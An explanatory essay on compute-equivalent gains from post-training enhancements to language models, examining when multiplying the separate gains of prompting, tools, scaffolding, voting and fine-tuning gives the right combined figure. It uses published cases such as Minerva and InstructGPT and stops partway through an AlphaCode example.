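# Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains of AI enhancements: when the product is right, too high or too low

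## What a compute-equivalent gain is, and why people multiply them

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves an AI model. It is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same result without the technique. If a better prompt raises a model's score on a mathematics test as much as training with five times the computation would have, the prompt's CEG on that test is 5.

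Developers can improve a language model in two ways. One is a larger training run, with more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). This takes more training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The other is to modify the finished model or change how it is used, which takes little compute compared with the original training. For example, they can put worked examples in the prompt, connect a calculator, generate a hundred answers and keep the best one, or train the model a little further on well-chosen text. These techniques are called post-training enhancements. People outside the company that built the model can apply many of them, so forecasters and risk assessors want to know how much they add, individually and together.

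Researchers report the improvements in units that can't be compared directly. Ten points on a competition-mathematics benchmark and ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge test are different amounts of progress, and some benchmarks don't use percentages at all. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, arguing that it tracks the general capability of models fairly well.

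### Four steps and a ratio

Their calculation runs as follows.

1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C and no enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Find C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
4. The CEG is C′/C.

All the training should be compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller budget would have reached the same score under any split between model size and data.

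The third step requires a baseline curve, which shows how the performance of unenhanced models changes with training compute. In an invented example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP answers 40% of a benchmark's questions, and every tenfold rise in compute adds 10 percentage points (a curve of this shape is log-linear). A new prompt raises the model's score to 47%. To gain those 7 points without the prompt, the model would need 10^0.7, or about 5, times as much training compute, so the prompt's CEG is about 5.

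The number is specific to one benchmark, one family of models and one scale. Davidson and colleagues point out that the gain could equally be defined in reverse, as the compute a developer could save by using the enhancement to reach the old score. The two definitions agree if the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale, but often it isn't. Some prompting techniques do little for small models and a lot for large ones.

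### Bounds and fitted curves

Hardly anyone can train a new model at exactly C′ to check the match, so people estimate the gain in one of two ways.

The first is to look for a small enhanced model that beats a larger plain one. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the CEG, since the plain model would need even more training to catch up. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored OpenAI's GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Toolformer's underlying model took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23, so the CEG is more than 20.

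The second way is to fit a baseline curve through the scores of several plain models and read C′ off it, which gives a point estimate. For example, researchers trained a verifier (a model that grades another model's answers) on human judgements of every step in a solution, whereas earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 8 percentage points. On the same benchmark, using 200 times the training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If the curve is log-linear, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or roughly 8 times the compute.

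Both methods can produce large errors. The second puts the score difference in an exponent, so a modest error in the slope causes a huge error in the CEG. For Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers, a fitted curve gave a CEG of 1,700 on the MATH benchmark, while the lower-bound method gave 67. With majority voting added, where the model answers many times and submits the most common answer, the fitted curve gave 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the curve's log-linear shape is the cause.

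The lower bound is safer, but it can still be too high. If the large plain model had too little data for its size, it scores worse than its compute should allow, and the small enhanced model beats it too easily. A benchmark on which plain models barely improve with scale also inflates the bound, because almost any enhancement will look equivalent to an enormous increase in training compute.

### Five kinds of enhancement

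Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise the model's work and pass information between copies of it), solution choice (generating several answers and selecting one), and data (producing better material for fine-tuning). The kinds overlap, since a scaffold usually generates several answers too. Here is one example of each, with the comparison its figure is based on.

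| Kind | Example | Comparison | CEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer | Beats GPT-3, which had about 20 times the training compute, on factual, mathematical and date questions | over 20 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers | Helps Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than growth to 540 billion parameters does | over 9 |
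| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent program that searches a tree of possible actions and tests code as it goes | GPT-3.5 with LATS beats GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a coding benchmark | over 10 |
| Solution choice | Verification: a verifier picks the best of 100 candidate answers | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 beats the 175-billion-parameter one on school mathematics problems | over 26 |
| Data | Data cleaning: fine-tuning on scientific papers with the formulae left intact | Fitted baseline curve on two STEM benchmarks | about 5 |

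These figures are from 2023 and cover models of the GPT-3 and PaLM generation, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves. They took each result from the paper that introduced the technique, and people who introduce a technique tend to choose benchmarks that show it off. In its web summary of the work, also titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the research organisation Epoch AI puts the typical gain between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks.

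An enhancement's CEG depends a good deal on which tasks count as relevant. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it has a translation tool. The CEG for data cleaning is about 5 on the STEM benchmarks in the table and above 67 on harder mathematical ones. Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for some scaffolds, either because there were too few data or because a bare language model can't do the task (running a chemistry experiment, for example), so there is no baseline curve to compare against.

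The chain-of-thought figure is probably the weakest in the table. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, so the authors made a second estimate from a different family of models and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless. The second set of tasks was less mathematical, so the two estimates don't flatly contradict each other. Still, if a forecaster multiplies by 9 when the right figure is 1.5, the product will be six times too large, apart from any error caused by interactions between enhancements.

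A CEG also excludes the compute needed to run the enhancement. Fine-tuning is done once and usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. But LATS needs about 80 times as much compute per coding problem as a direct answer, and verification needs about 200 times as much.

### From single gains to a product

A stack is a set of enhancements used on one model at the same time. Suppose a stack combines a prompt with a CEG of 5 on some benchmark, a tool with a CEG of 10 and a round of fine-tuning with a CEG of 4, each measured on the plain model. The quick way to estimate the stack's CEG is to multiply, which gives 5 × 10 × 4 = 200. People often do this by adding orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The three gains are about 0.7, 1 and 0.6 OOMs, which add up to 2.3 OOMs, or a factor of about 200. If the model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, this estimate implies that with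 all three enhancements it will perform like a plain model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The product rule is the assumption that the CEG of a stack equals the product of the separate CEGs. One reason people use it is that they lack data on combinations. Ten enhancements can be combined in 1,023 ways, including each one on its own, and most papers test only the technique they are about.

People also multiply CEGs because they are expressed as multiples of compute, and real compute does multiply. Twice as many chips running for three times as long perform six times as many operations. But a CEG only means that two scores matched. In the toy stack, the developer adds the tool to the old model plus a new prompt, not to a model trained with five times the compute. The tool's factor of 10 was measured on the plain model, and it may be different once the new prompt is in place.

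Davidson and colleagues do a multiplication of their own that shows the difference. InstructGPT was OpenAI's version of GPT-3 with two rounds of extra training: fine-tuning on human demonstrations, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer. They credit the fine-tuning with a factor of more than 30 in raters' preferences and the RLHF with more than 130, and multiply to get more than 3,900. The RLHF factor, however, describes an improvement over a model that already had the fine-tuning. It is a marginal gain, and multiplying marginal gains is a weaker assumption than multiplying gains that were all measured on the plain model. (They also think this number too optimistic, because rater preference is exactly what RLHF optimises.)

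### Effective compute and "counting the OOMs"

Such products fit a framework that forecasters already had. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* defines effective compute as training compute times the gain in compute efficiency. If better training methods let a developer reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute, then a run of 10^25 FLOP with those methods has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, the better methods shift the baseline curve to the left. The writer adds that this picture is too simple, because a method may help more at one scale than at another, in which case the old and new curves aren't parallel.

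The best-known use of the idea is in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays on the near future of AI by a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner's method is to "count the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) from three drivers of progress: physical compute, algorithmic efficiencies (methods that produce a better base model for the same compute), and "unhobbling" (removing obvious handicaps from a model that is already capable). Unhobbling includes chain of thought, RLHF, tools, scaffolding and longer context, so it largely overlaps with post-training enhancements.

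He does add the OOMs from the first two drivers. By his estimates, physical compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and algorithmic efficiencies contributed another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute. He expects 3 to 6 more in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, or a factor of 100,000.

His treatment of unhobbling is less clear. Early in the chapter he promises to "trace the scaleup for each in units of effective compute", where "each" covers all three drivers. He then gives conversions: more than 100x for RLHF as judged by human raters, more than 10x for chain of thought on mathematics and reasoning, and 5x to 30x for techniques such as scaffolding and tools, which he takes from Epoch AI's survey. Multiplying the gains from RLHF, chain of thought and one further technique would give between 3.7 and 4.5 OOMs,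 about as much as the whole growth in physical compute over the period.

Aschenbrenner doesn't take that step. His headline chart of effective compute covers only base models, and he notes in the caption that unhobblings are not pictured. He writes that it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale" with the other two drivers, and says only that the gains are of at least roughly similar magnitude. He also keeps them separate in his totals, which are 4.5 to 6 OOMs "plus" major unhobbling gains for the past, and 3 to 6 OOMs plus step-changes in usefulness for the future. He speculates that models able to work on a problem for months might gain the equivalent of 3 OOMs of training, but he leaves those 3 OOMs out of the forecast. A later chart shows unhobbling next to the other drivers, but he captions it a rough illustration.

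So the essay is an example of adding OOMs across compute and training methods, but a poor example of multiplying enhancements. Readers can easily come away thinking it is a good one, an impression that his opening promise supports but his arithmetic doesn't. The online summary *situational awareness summarized part 1*, for example, lists unhobbling among the factors whose effect he estimates and then reports as effective compute.

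Critics of Aschenbrenner's essay accept that floating-point operations can be counted and that chain of thought and scaffolding improve models, but they object to the unit. They argue that an order of magnitude (OOM) covering compute, algorithms and unhobbling together measures nothing anyone could check, and that putting unhobbling on a logarithmic scale suggests an exponential trend for which there is no evidence. Defenders reply that the unit has a clear meaning, since an unhobbling is worth as many OOMs as the increase in training FLOP that would have improved performance equally. They accept that the estimates are rough, as Aschenbrenner himself admits, but maintain that the quantity being estimated is real.

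The reply is right about the definition, which is the same as the CEG's. For a single technique, on a benchmark where plain models improve steadily with scale, the number of OOMs can be checked as well as anything else in the field. Without that steady improvement, it can't. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, and 14 to 23% inside an agent scaffold called Devin. Converting that jump into OOMs requires knowing how much extra training would take a bare model from 2% to 14%, which can't be worked out from two scores for one base model. The critics are also right that a gain in OOMs is only the logarithm of a ratio and doesn't imply that another gain will follow next year.

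Neither side examines the multiplication itself. His 100x comes from raters' preferences, his 10x from mathematics and reasoning, and the survey's 5x to 30x from a mixture of benchmarks. The product of the three would not be the CEG of a stack on any one benchmark, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. The product rule can be true or false only for gains measured on the same benchmark.

### What Davidson and colleagues thought of the product

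Davidson and colleagues, whose figures people multiply, did not endorse multiplying them. They expected researchers to keep combining enhancements. The combinations they found in the literature had the highest CEGs in their survey, though they had little confidence in those numbers. They warn that a combination's CEG may differ from the product of the individual CEGs, which is what one might "naively expect" it to be. They suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements serve the same task, which would make the true figure much lower than the product.

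Their argument for this is short: the product would soon become extremely high. It is easy to see what they mean. The five figures in the table above multiply to 234,000, or about 5.4 OOMs, which falls inside Aschenbrenner's range for the entire growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It is hard to believe that a prompt, some tools, a scaffold, a verifier and a cleaner dataset could together do as much for one model. (The five come from different benchmarks, so even this product is only a way of showing how fast the numbers grow.)

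An absurd total is weaker evidence against the product rule than it looks, because the separate gains could be too high. Replacing 9 with 1.5 for chain of thought lowers the total to 39,000 without changing the rule. Correcting the other figures for favorable benchmarks and undertrained baselines would lower it further. Testing whether enhancements interfere with each other requires the separate gains and the combined gain from the same model on the same benchmark. Davidson and colleagues knew of few studies that reported both, and they say they did not have enough data to study the question. They recommended controlled experiments with different combinations of enhancements, and a search for a ceiling on what any number of them could add. Knowing of such a ceiling would help policymakers predict how much more dangerous an existing model might become.

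## Theory: the conditions under which the product is correct

We can state the product rule's assumptions using the scores of one family of models on one benchmark. Let f0(C) be the score of a plain model trained with compute C. Let fA(C) be the score of that model with enhancement A, and fAB(C) its score with both A and B. All three scores rise as compute grows.

In this notation, the CEG of A at compute C is the factor gA(C) that satisfies

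f0(gA(C) × C) = fA(C).

The CEG of the pair, gAB(C), satisfies the same equation with fAB(C) on the right.

Now suppose a model already has A, and a developer adds B. The marginal gain of B is the factor m by which the training compute of a model with A would have to grow to do as well:

fA(m × C) = fAB(C).

The left-hand side is the score of a model with A that took m × C to train. By the definition of A's CEG, a plain model needs gA(m × C) times that compute to reach the same score. Dividing the total by C gives the CEG of the pair:

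gAB(C) = m × gA(m × C).

This equation holds for any two enhancements, provided the baseline curve rises far enough to reach the combined score. The product rule is a different equation, gAB(C) = gA(C) × gB(C). The two agree if B is worth as much on top of A as on the plain model, so that m = gB(C), and if A is worth the same factor at compute m × C as at C. (They can also agree by luck, when two deviations happen to cancel.)

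The product can be wrong solely because an enhancement's gain changes with scale. Suppose a prompt gives a 10x gain at every scale, with or without a certain tool, while the tool gives 4x for models trained with 10^24 FLOP and 8x for models trained with 10^25. Multiplying the gains at 10^24 FLOP gives 40x, but the correct combined gain is 80x. A 10^24 FLOP model with both enhancements performs like a 10^25 FLOP model with only the tool, and the tool gives 8x at that scale.

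If the developer adds the prompt first and the tool afterwards, the total is still 80x, but the split between them changes. The prompt contributes 10x, and the tool contributes 8x instead of the 4x it contributes alone. So a gain that changes with scale in one order looks like an interaction in the other. Gains change with scale in practice. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the gain from switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer was 6.3x in small training runs and 26x in runs thirty times larger.

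Multiplying marginal gains is safer, since the equation for gAB already contains m. It requires only that A's gain stays the same between C and m × C. In a longer stack, the gain of every enhancement except the last has to stay the same across scales. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues multiplied 30 for fine-tuning by 130 for RLHF, which means assuming that fine-tuning would still give a gain of 30 for a model with 130 times the compute. To avoid even that assumption, one can use the plain curve to convert the score at each stage into a CEG, then divide each CEG by the one before. The factors then multiply to the right total, but the method requires measuring the whole stack first, so it can't be used to predict the total.

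### The interaction ratio

The interaction ratio is the measured CEG of the combination divided by the product of the separate CEGs. With the equation above, it splits into two factors:

gAB(C) / (gA(C) × gB(C)) = [m / gB(C)] × [gA(m × C) / gA(C)].

The left bracket compares B on top of A with B alone, and the right bracket compares A at the larger scale with A at the original scale. For the prompt and the tool, the brackets are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 2 and the gains compound.

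If B adds nothing once A is in place, the pair is worth gA, and the ratio of its actual gain to the product is 1/gB. For two enhancements worth 10x each, the ratio therefore can't fall below 0.1 unless adding one to the other reduces the total gain, but it has no corresponding upper limit.

### "Independent" depends on the baseline curve

Even if two enhancements work independently of each other, whether the product rule holds depends on how plain models improve with compute.

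Suppose a model answers 40% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and enhancements A and B each fix a quarter of the failures when used alone, raising accuracy to 55%. If the fixes are statistically independent, a failure remains with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 when both are used. The error rate then falls from 60% to 33.75%, and accuracy rises to 66.25%.

We can convert this into a CEG using either of two possible baseline curves. On a log-linear curve, each tenfold rise in compute adds 15 points. On a proportional curve, each tenfold rise removes a quarter of the remaining errors. A and B are worth 10x each on both curves, so the product is 100x, but the CEG of the pair depends on the curve and on which failures the two enhancements repair.

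| Failures that B repairs | Accuracy with both | CEG on the log-linear curve | CEG on the proportional curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same ones as A | 55% | 10x | 10x |
| Statistically independent of A's | 66.25% | 56x | 100x |
| Only ones that A leaves | 70% | 100x | 257x |

On the log-linear curve, multiplying the gains is equivalent to adding the percentage-point improvements, so the product is correct only if A and B fix entirely different failures. On the proportional curve, it is equivalent to assuming that A and B fix failures statistically independently. The same experimental result of 66.25% therefore gives an interaction ratio of 0.56 on the log-linear curve and 1 on the proportional curve.

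The curves are hard to tell apart. They agree at 40% and at 55%, and at a hundred times the original compute they differ by less than 4 points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, chance alone shifts a score in that region by about 2 points. The log-linear curve also reaches 100% after four tenfold increases in compute, so no combination of enhancements can have a gain above 10,000x from this starting point, but the product for five 10x enhancements is 100,000x.

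Pharmacologists face the same choice when they ask whether two drugs interact. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, compare the two standard reference models. Bliss independence combines the drugs' effects like probabilities, which is the calculation behind the 66.25%. Loewe additivity converts effects into doses through each drug's dose-response curve, so that a drug combined with itself counts as no interaction. One set of measurements can show synergy under one model and antagonism under the other. Researchers agreed in 1992 that anyone claiming synergy should name the model, and an interaction ratio needs its baseline curve stated for the same reason. (*The many dimensions of combination therapy* traces the models to different situations: Bliss independence to drugs with different targets, Loewe additivity to drugs with the same one.)

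### Why enhancements overlap

The simplest cause of overlap is that two enhancements fix the same errors. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips. Majority voting also removes many of them, because a slip in one answer rarely recurs in most of the others. Once the model has the calculator, voting has fewer slips left to correct. The amount of overlap depends on the benchmark, and would be smaller if half the questions tested something other than arithmetic.

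Techniques with nothing in common can also overlap, because some failures are easier to repair than others. Suppose that, of the earlier model's 60 failures in 100 questions, 30 are near misses and 30 are beyond repair. A and B each repair half of the near misses, independently. Each alone still raises accuracy to 55%. Together they repair 22.5 failures, which raises accuracy to 62.5%, and on the log-linear curve the pair is worth 32x rather than 56x. I expect most real benchmarks to contain a similar mixture.

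Other enhancements are alternatives to each other, so a developer who adopts one gives up the others. If an old prompt gives a 5x gain and a better one gives 8x, a model with the better prompt has a gain of 8x, not the product of 40x. Davidson and colleagues describe LATS as unifying many earlier techniques, and it outperforms ReAct, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts. A forecaster who lists Tree of Thoughts and LATS as separate gains counts the tree search twice.

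### The shared inference budget

Many enhancements also share a resource, inference compute, which is the compute spent running the model. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied how far developers can substitute it for training compute. They expect two techniques to interfere if they work by the same mechanism. For example, tree search and repeated sampling probably don't combine well, because both query the model many times. In the board game Hex, tree search combined almost perfectly in OOMs with a different balance of model size and training data, but they regard that as a special case. They expect combinations to save at most 2 to 3 OOMs of training compute, except on tasks where solutions are easy to check.

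Under a fixed compute budget, using one technique leaves less compute for the others. Verification uses 200 times as much compute as a direct answer because the model writes 100 candidates and a verifier reads each one. Chain of thought makes an answer up to 10 times as long. If a direct answer takes 1 unit of compute and every candidate is 10 times as long, writing and checking each candidate takes about 20 units instead of 2. A budget of 200 units then covers 10 candidates instead of 100, but the verifier's separate gain was measured with all 100.

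Without a fixed budget, the increases in inference compute multiply. By the 2023 figures, chain of thought (10x), verification (200x) and LATS (80x) together take 160,000 times the inference compute of a direct answer. If a direct answer costs a tenth of a cent, an answer from this stack costs $160. LATS already evaluates its own attempts, so a sensible developer would drop the duplicated steps, but would then also lose some of the separate gains.

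The separate CEGs of the three techniques (at least 9, 26 and 10) multiply to 2,340, so the stack would match the effect of 3.4 OOMs more training compute by using 5.2 OOMs more inference compute. That ratio is plausible, since according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM more pre-training compute. In an example from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a model needs about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300) to match the score of a model with ten times its training compute on a benchmark of hard science questions.

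But such exchange rates don't hold indefinitely. Villalobos and Atkinson expect savings of 3 to 4 OOMs only on tasks such as coding and formal proofs, where a computer can check a huge number of attempts. On other tasks, the product for these three techniques already exceeds their limit.

Experiments with equal budgets suggest that some techniques are mostly different ways to spend the same compute. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave each technique about 20 queries per question. Majority voting used them to generate 20 separate answers, debate used them for three rounds among six copies of the model, and Reflexion used them for ten attempts with a self-critique between attempts. Voting did at least as well as the other two on all five datasets. Debate and voting both use their first six queries to generate independent answers. After that, debate improved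 more slowly than voting, apparently because the copies' answers became more alike.

The simple method doesn't always win at equal budgets. On a number puzzle called Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts clearly beat voting with GPT-4, where voting had stopped improving, but did worse than voting with GPT-3.5. Those models are old, but *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer ones. It compared single models with five multi-agent designs, using the same number of reasoning tokens, on questions that require several linked facts. The single model came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

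Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the gain of a multi-agent system into parts due to extra compute and to coordination. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark from one earlier study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five copies 71.5%, and a simple vote on five answers 74.7%. Debate and voting both look like enhancements over a single answer, but the debate begins with the same five answers that the vote uses, and the discussion afterwards lowers accuracy by about 3 points compared with voting at once. Multiplying the two gains would count the five answers twice and miss the loss from discussion. In nine published studies, 53 of the 123 multi-agent results that beat a single answer did not beat a baseline with several samples.

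### Why enhancements compound

Compounding occurs when one enhancement supplies something that another needs. Suppose a model can run code but must answer in a single reply and never sees the output. The tool then adds nothing, so its CEG is 1x. Suppose instead that a scaffold feeds results back to the model and lets it try again, but the model can't run code. The scaffold's CEG is also 1x. Together, the two might have a CEG of 100x. The product of their separate gains is 1, so the interaction ratio is 100. No adjustment to the separate gains could have predicted this, because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

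Testing every pair of enhancements may not be enough either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example with three random bits, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any one or two of the bits reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. The example concerns evidence divided among agents, but enhancements could behave the same way. A tool, a scaffold that returns its output, and fine-tuning that teaches the model when to call it might help only when all three are present. With ten enhancements, there are 45 pairs and 120 triples to test.

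Tasks with several steps produce a milder form of this effect. Suppose an agent has to find a faulty file and then fix it, and succeeds at each step half the time, so it completes 25% of its tasks. Enhancement A makes the search reliable and enhancement B makes the repair reliable. Each alone raises completion to 50%, a gain of 25 points. Together they raise it to 100%, a gain of 75 points, although the separate gains add up to 50.

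The result also depends on the baseline curve. If each tenfold rise in compute adds 25 points, A and B are worth 10x each and 1,000x together, which is ten times the product. If each tenfold rise instead doubles the completion rate, they are worth 100x together, and the product is exactly right. Even so, the product may well be too low on agent benchmarks that give credit only for a finished task.

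Enhancements can also compound when the gain from one grows with scale, as with the prompt and the tool earlier. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, so an enhancement that made a small model more capable might also increase the gain from the tools. It might not, because the small model could match a larger one's score without gaining its other abilities.

### What a flat baseline does

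On a log-linear curve that rises s points per tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement that adds d points has a CEG of 10^(d/s). The CEG therefore rises steeply as the curve flattens. An enhancement that adds 10 points has a CEG of 10 if the slope is 10 points, 100 if it is 5, and 100,000 if it is 2. If plain models don't improve with more compute, no amount of compute will match the enhanced model, so the CEG doesn't exist.

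Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain from LATS at about 400x on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, but call the estimate very uncertain. LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, and two plain models about a factor of ten apart in compute differed by 15 points, which gives 10^(39/15). A 12-point difference between those two models would have given about 1,800x, and an 18-point difference about 150x.

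A single factor like this dominates any product that contains it. The product of 5, 5 and 100,000 is 2.5 million, and almost all of that comes from the flat curve. A falling curve distorts the product just as badly by making it too low. On the dataset where the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, the formula gives chain of thought a CEG of 0.05, which would cut the product for a whole stack by a factor of 20 even though the technique raised the score.

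A curve that flattens only near the top can make enhancements appear to compound. Suppose plain models gain 10 points per tenfold rise in compute up to 80%, and 2 points after that. Two enhancements each add 15 points to a model that scores 60%, so each is equivalent to 32x compute and the product is 1,000x. Together they add 26 points, less than the sum of 30. But the last 6 points are above 80%, where plain models need 1,000x the compute to gain them, so the pair is equivalent to 100,000x. The interaction ratio is 100, even though the two techniques overlap when measured in percentage points.

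### Errors in a product

Even if the enhancements don't interact, errors in the separate gains carry over to the product. Suppose five papers each report a gain of 5x when the true gain is 3x. The product of the reported gains is 3,125x, and the true product is 243x. Each gain is overstated by two-thirds, which is small by the standards of CEG estimates, but the product is too high by a factor of about 13.

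Independent errors in the individual gains distort the product less than errors in the same direction, because they partly cancel. If each of five gains is uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 5. If all five gains are off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32.

We have good reason to expect errors in the same direction. Suppose a researcher tries six versions of a prompt, each truly worth 3x, and random error typically shifts each measurement by a factor of 1.5. Even an honest researcher will measure a gain of about 5x for the best of the six, and that is the one that goes into the paper. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines its size for a chosen treatment as the gap between the estimate and the true mean. *MUSE* (2025),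 a paper on designing experiments with many treatments, cites earlier work on the same problem in totals, where adding up the effects of only the experiments with significant results inflates the overall estimate.

In the survey that supplies most of the CEGs, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest CEG when a benchmark offered several comparisons between a small enhanced model and a larger plain one. This selection is reasonable for lower bounds, since the highest valid bound is the most informative, but it also favors comparisons in which chance helped the enhanced model.

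Selection also makes overlap look worse than it is. In the example with five papers, suppose the product rule is exactly right and a team accurately measures the whole stack at 243x. Dividing that by the published 3,125x gives an interaction ratio of 0.08, which looks like severe overlap but is due entirely to the winner's curse. To avoid this error, the team would have to remeasure the five gains itself, on the same model as the stack and with questions that nobody used to choose the enhancements.

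## Published results that report enhancements singly and together

Testing whether the gains from two enhancements multiply requires four scores: the plain model, the model with A, the model with B, and the model with both. A baseline curve converts the last three scores into CEGs, which are used to calculate the interaction ratio. Most papers report only three of the four scores. A team usually adds one technique to the plain model, then adds a second on top, and publishes the score at each stage. This leaves out the score for the model with only the second technique.

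Borrowing the missing score from another paper is risky, because published scores differ even for the same plain model. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a working draft by Lifland, Becker and Campos for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, lists four published scores for plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The scores were 67, 80, 82 and 87%. With CodeT, a technique in which the model writes tests for its own programs, GPT-4 scored 81%. The apparent effect of CodeT therefore ranges from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 6, depending on which plain score is used.

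The cases below are also historical, from papers published between 2021 and 2023, but they include most of the published combinations for which anyone has worked out a CEG.

### Majority voting after fine-tuning

Minerva is PaLM fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gains on four benchmarks, with and without majority voting. The last column of the table shows the combined gain divided by the gain from fine-tuning, which is the factor due to voting.

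| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Added by voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700x | 1,200,000x | about 700x |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67x | 2,400x | about 36x |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions) | 5x | 12x | 2.4x |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5x | 6x | 1.2x |

Voting is unlikely to be worth 600 times more on one mathematics benchmark than on another. It used more answers per question on the two hard benchmarks (over 64 times the inference compute of a single answer, compared with over 16 times on the other two), but that can't explain a difference of this size.

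The baseline curve probably explains most of it. The largest PaLM took 67 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so the curve rests on less than 2 OOMs of data. Even measured from the smallest PaLM, a gain of 1.2 million corresponds to a plain model with 18,000 times the training compute of the largest one. Nobody knows how such a model would score on MATH. The estimate extends a straight line that far, and the paper gives this as the reason to distrust it. Voting added about 88% as many percentage points on MATH as fine-tuning had, which is a big improvement, but using that line to express it as "700x" is misleading.

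Lifland and colleagues worked out the compute-equivalent gain from majority voting without the fine-tuning, using results from the paper that introduced the method under the name self-consistency. They compared the points that voting added with the points separating PaLM from LaMDA, an older Google model with a seventh of the training compute. The gain was 2x on two sets of arithmetic word problems, 1.7x on GSM8k, and 1.5x and 1.4x on the easier and harder parts of a science test called ARC.

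Only GSM8k appears in both sets of estimates. The product there is 5 × 1.7 = 8.5x, and the combination came out at 6x, so the interaction ratio is 0.7, a mild overlap. I wouldn't lean on it, for several reasons:

- LaMDA and PaLM are different families of models, so the 1.7x reflects more than a difference in compute.
- The self-consistency paper had the model vote over chains of thought. "Alone" here only means without the fine-tuning.
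- The 5 and the 6 are round numbers. The factor added by voting could be anything from 1.0 to 1.4.
- In their discussion, Davidson and colleagues put the combined gain on "STEM benchmarks" at 30x, although their table has 6x and 12x. They don't explain the difference. With 30x, the ratio on GSM8k becomes 3.5, and the same two techniques compound.

Carrying the 2x over to MATH would be even worse, because a separate gain on one benchmark can't replace a missing score on another. Voting alone on MATH might well have a CEG in the hundreds too, since its estimate would have to use the same doubtful baseline curve. Using 2x instead would give an interaction ratio of about 350, which could make the compounding look much stronger than it is.

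### Gains measured one after another

InstructGPT has a product in the literature, but no test of it. Davidson and colleagues multiplied over 30x for fine-tuning by over 130x for RLHF to get their 3,900x. The 30x is itself a gain over a model with a good prompt, and the prompt had already improved the ratings more than 130 times the compute would have. (Including the prompt would make the product over 500,000x. They leave it out because they are estimating the gain from the extra training.)

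Because these are marginal gains, their product is right as long as fine-tuning is worth the same factor at a much larger scale, whether or not the two techniques are independent. We can't tell from the InstructGPT results whether it is. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the smallest in the comparison has 1.3 billion. All sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the largest used about 130 times as much compute as the smallest. The RLHF figure therefore means that the smallest model with RLHF beat the largest model with fine-tuning alone. To complete the calculation, we would need to know how big a plain model has to be to match that largest fine-tuned one, but there was no bigger GPT-3 to compare it with. The factor of 30 must come from a fine-tuned model of about 6 billion parameters or fewer, because no plain GPT-3 had 30 times the compute of a larger one.

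InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat plain GPT-3 with 175 billion on three benchmarks, one of truthfulness and two of summarising. This direct comparison puts the gain from the whole package above 130x, a lower figure than multiplication gives. On most other language benchmarks, the package brought little or no gain.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, has more steps. It writes many candidate programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests, and submits ten of the rest. Its developers added six techniques one at a time. The table shows the share of problems that the 1-billion-parameter model solved when it wrote 1,000 candidates per problem.

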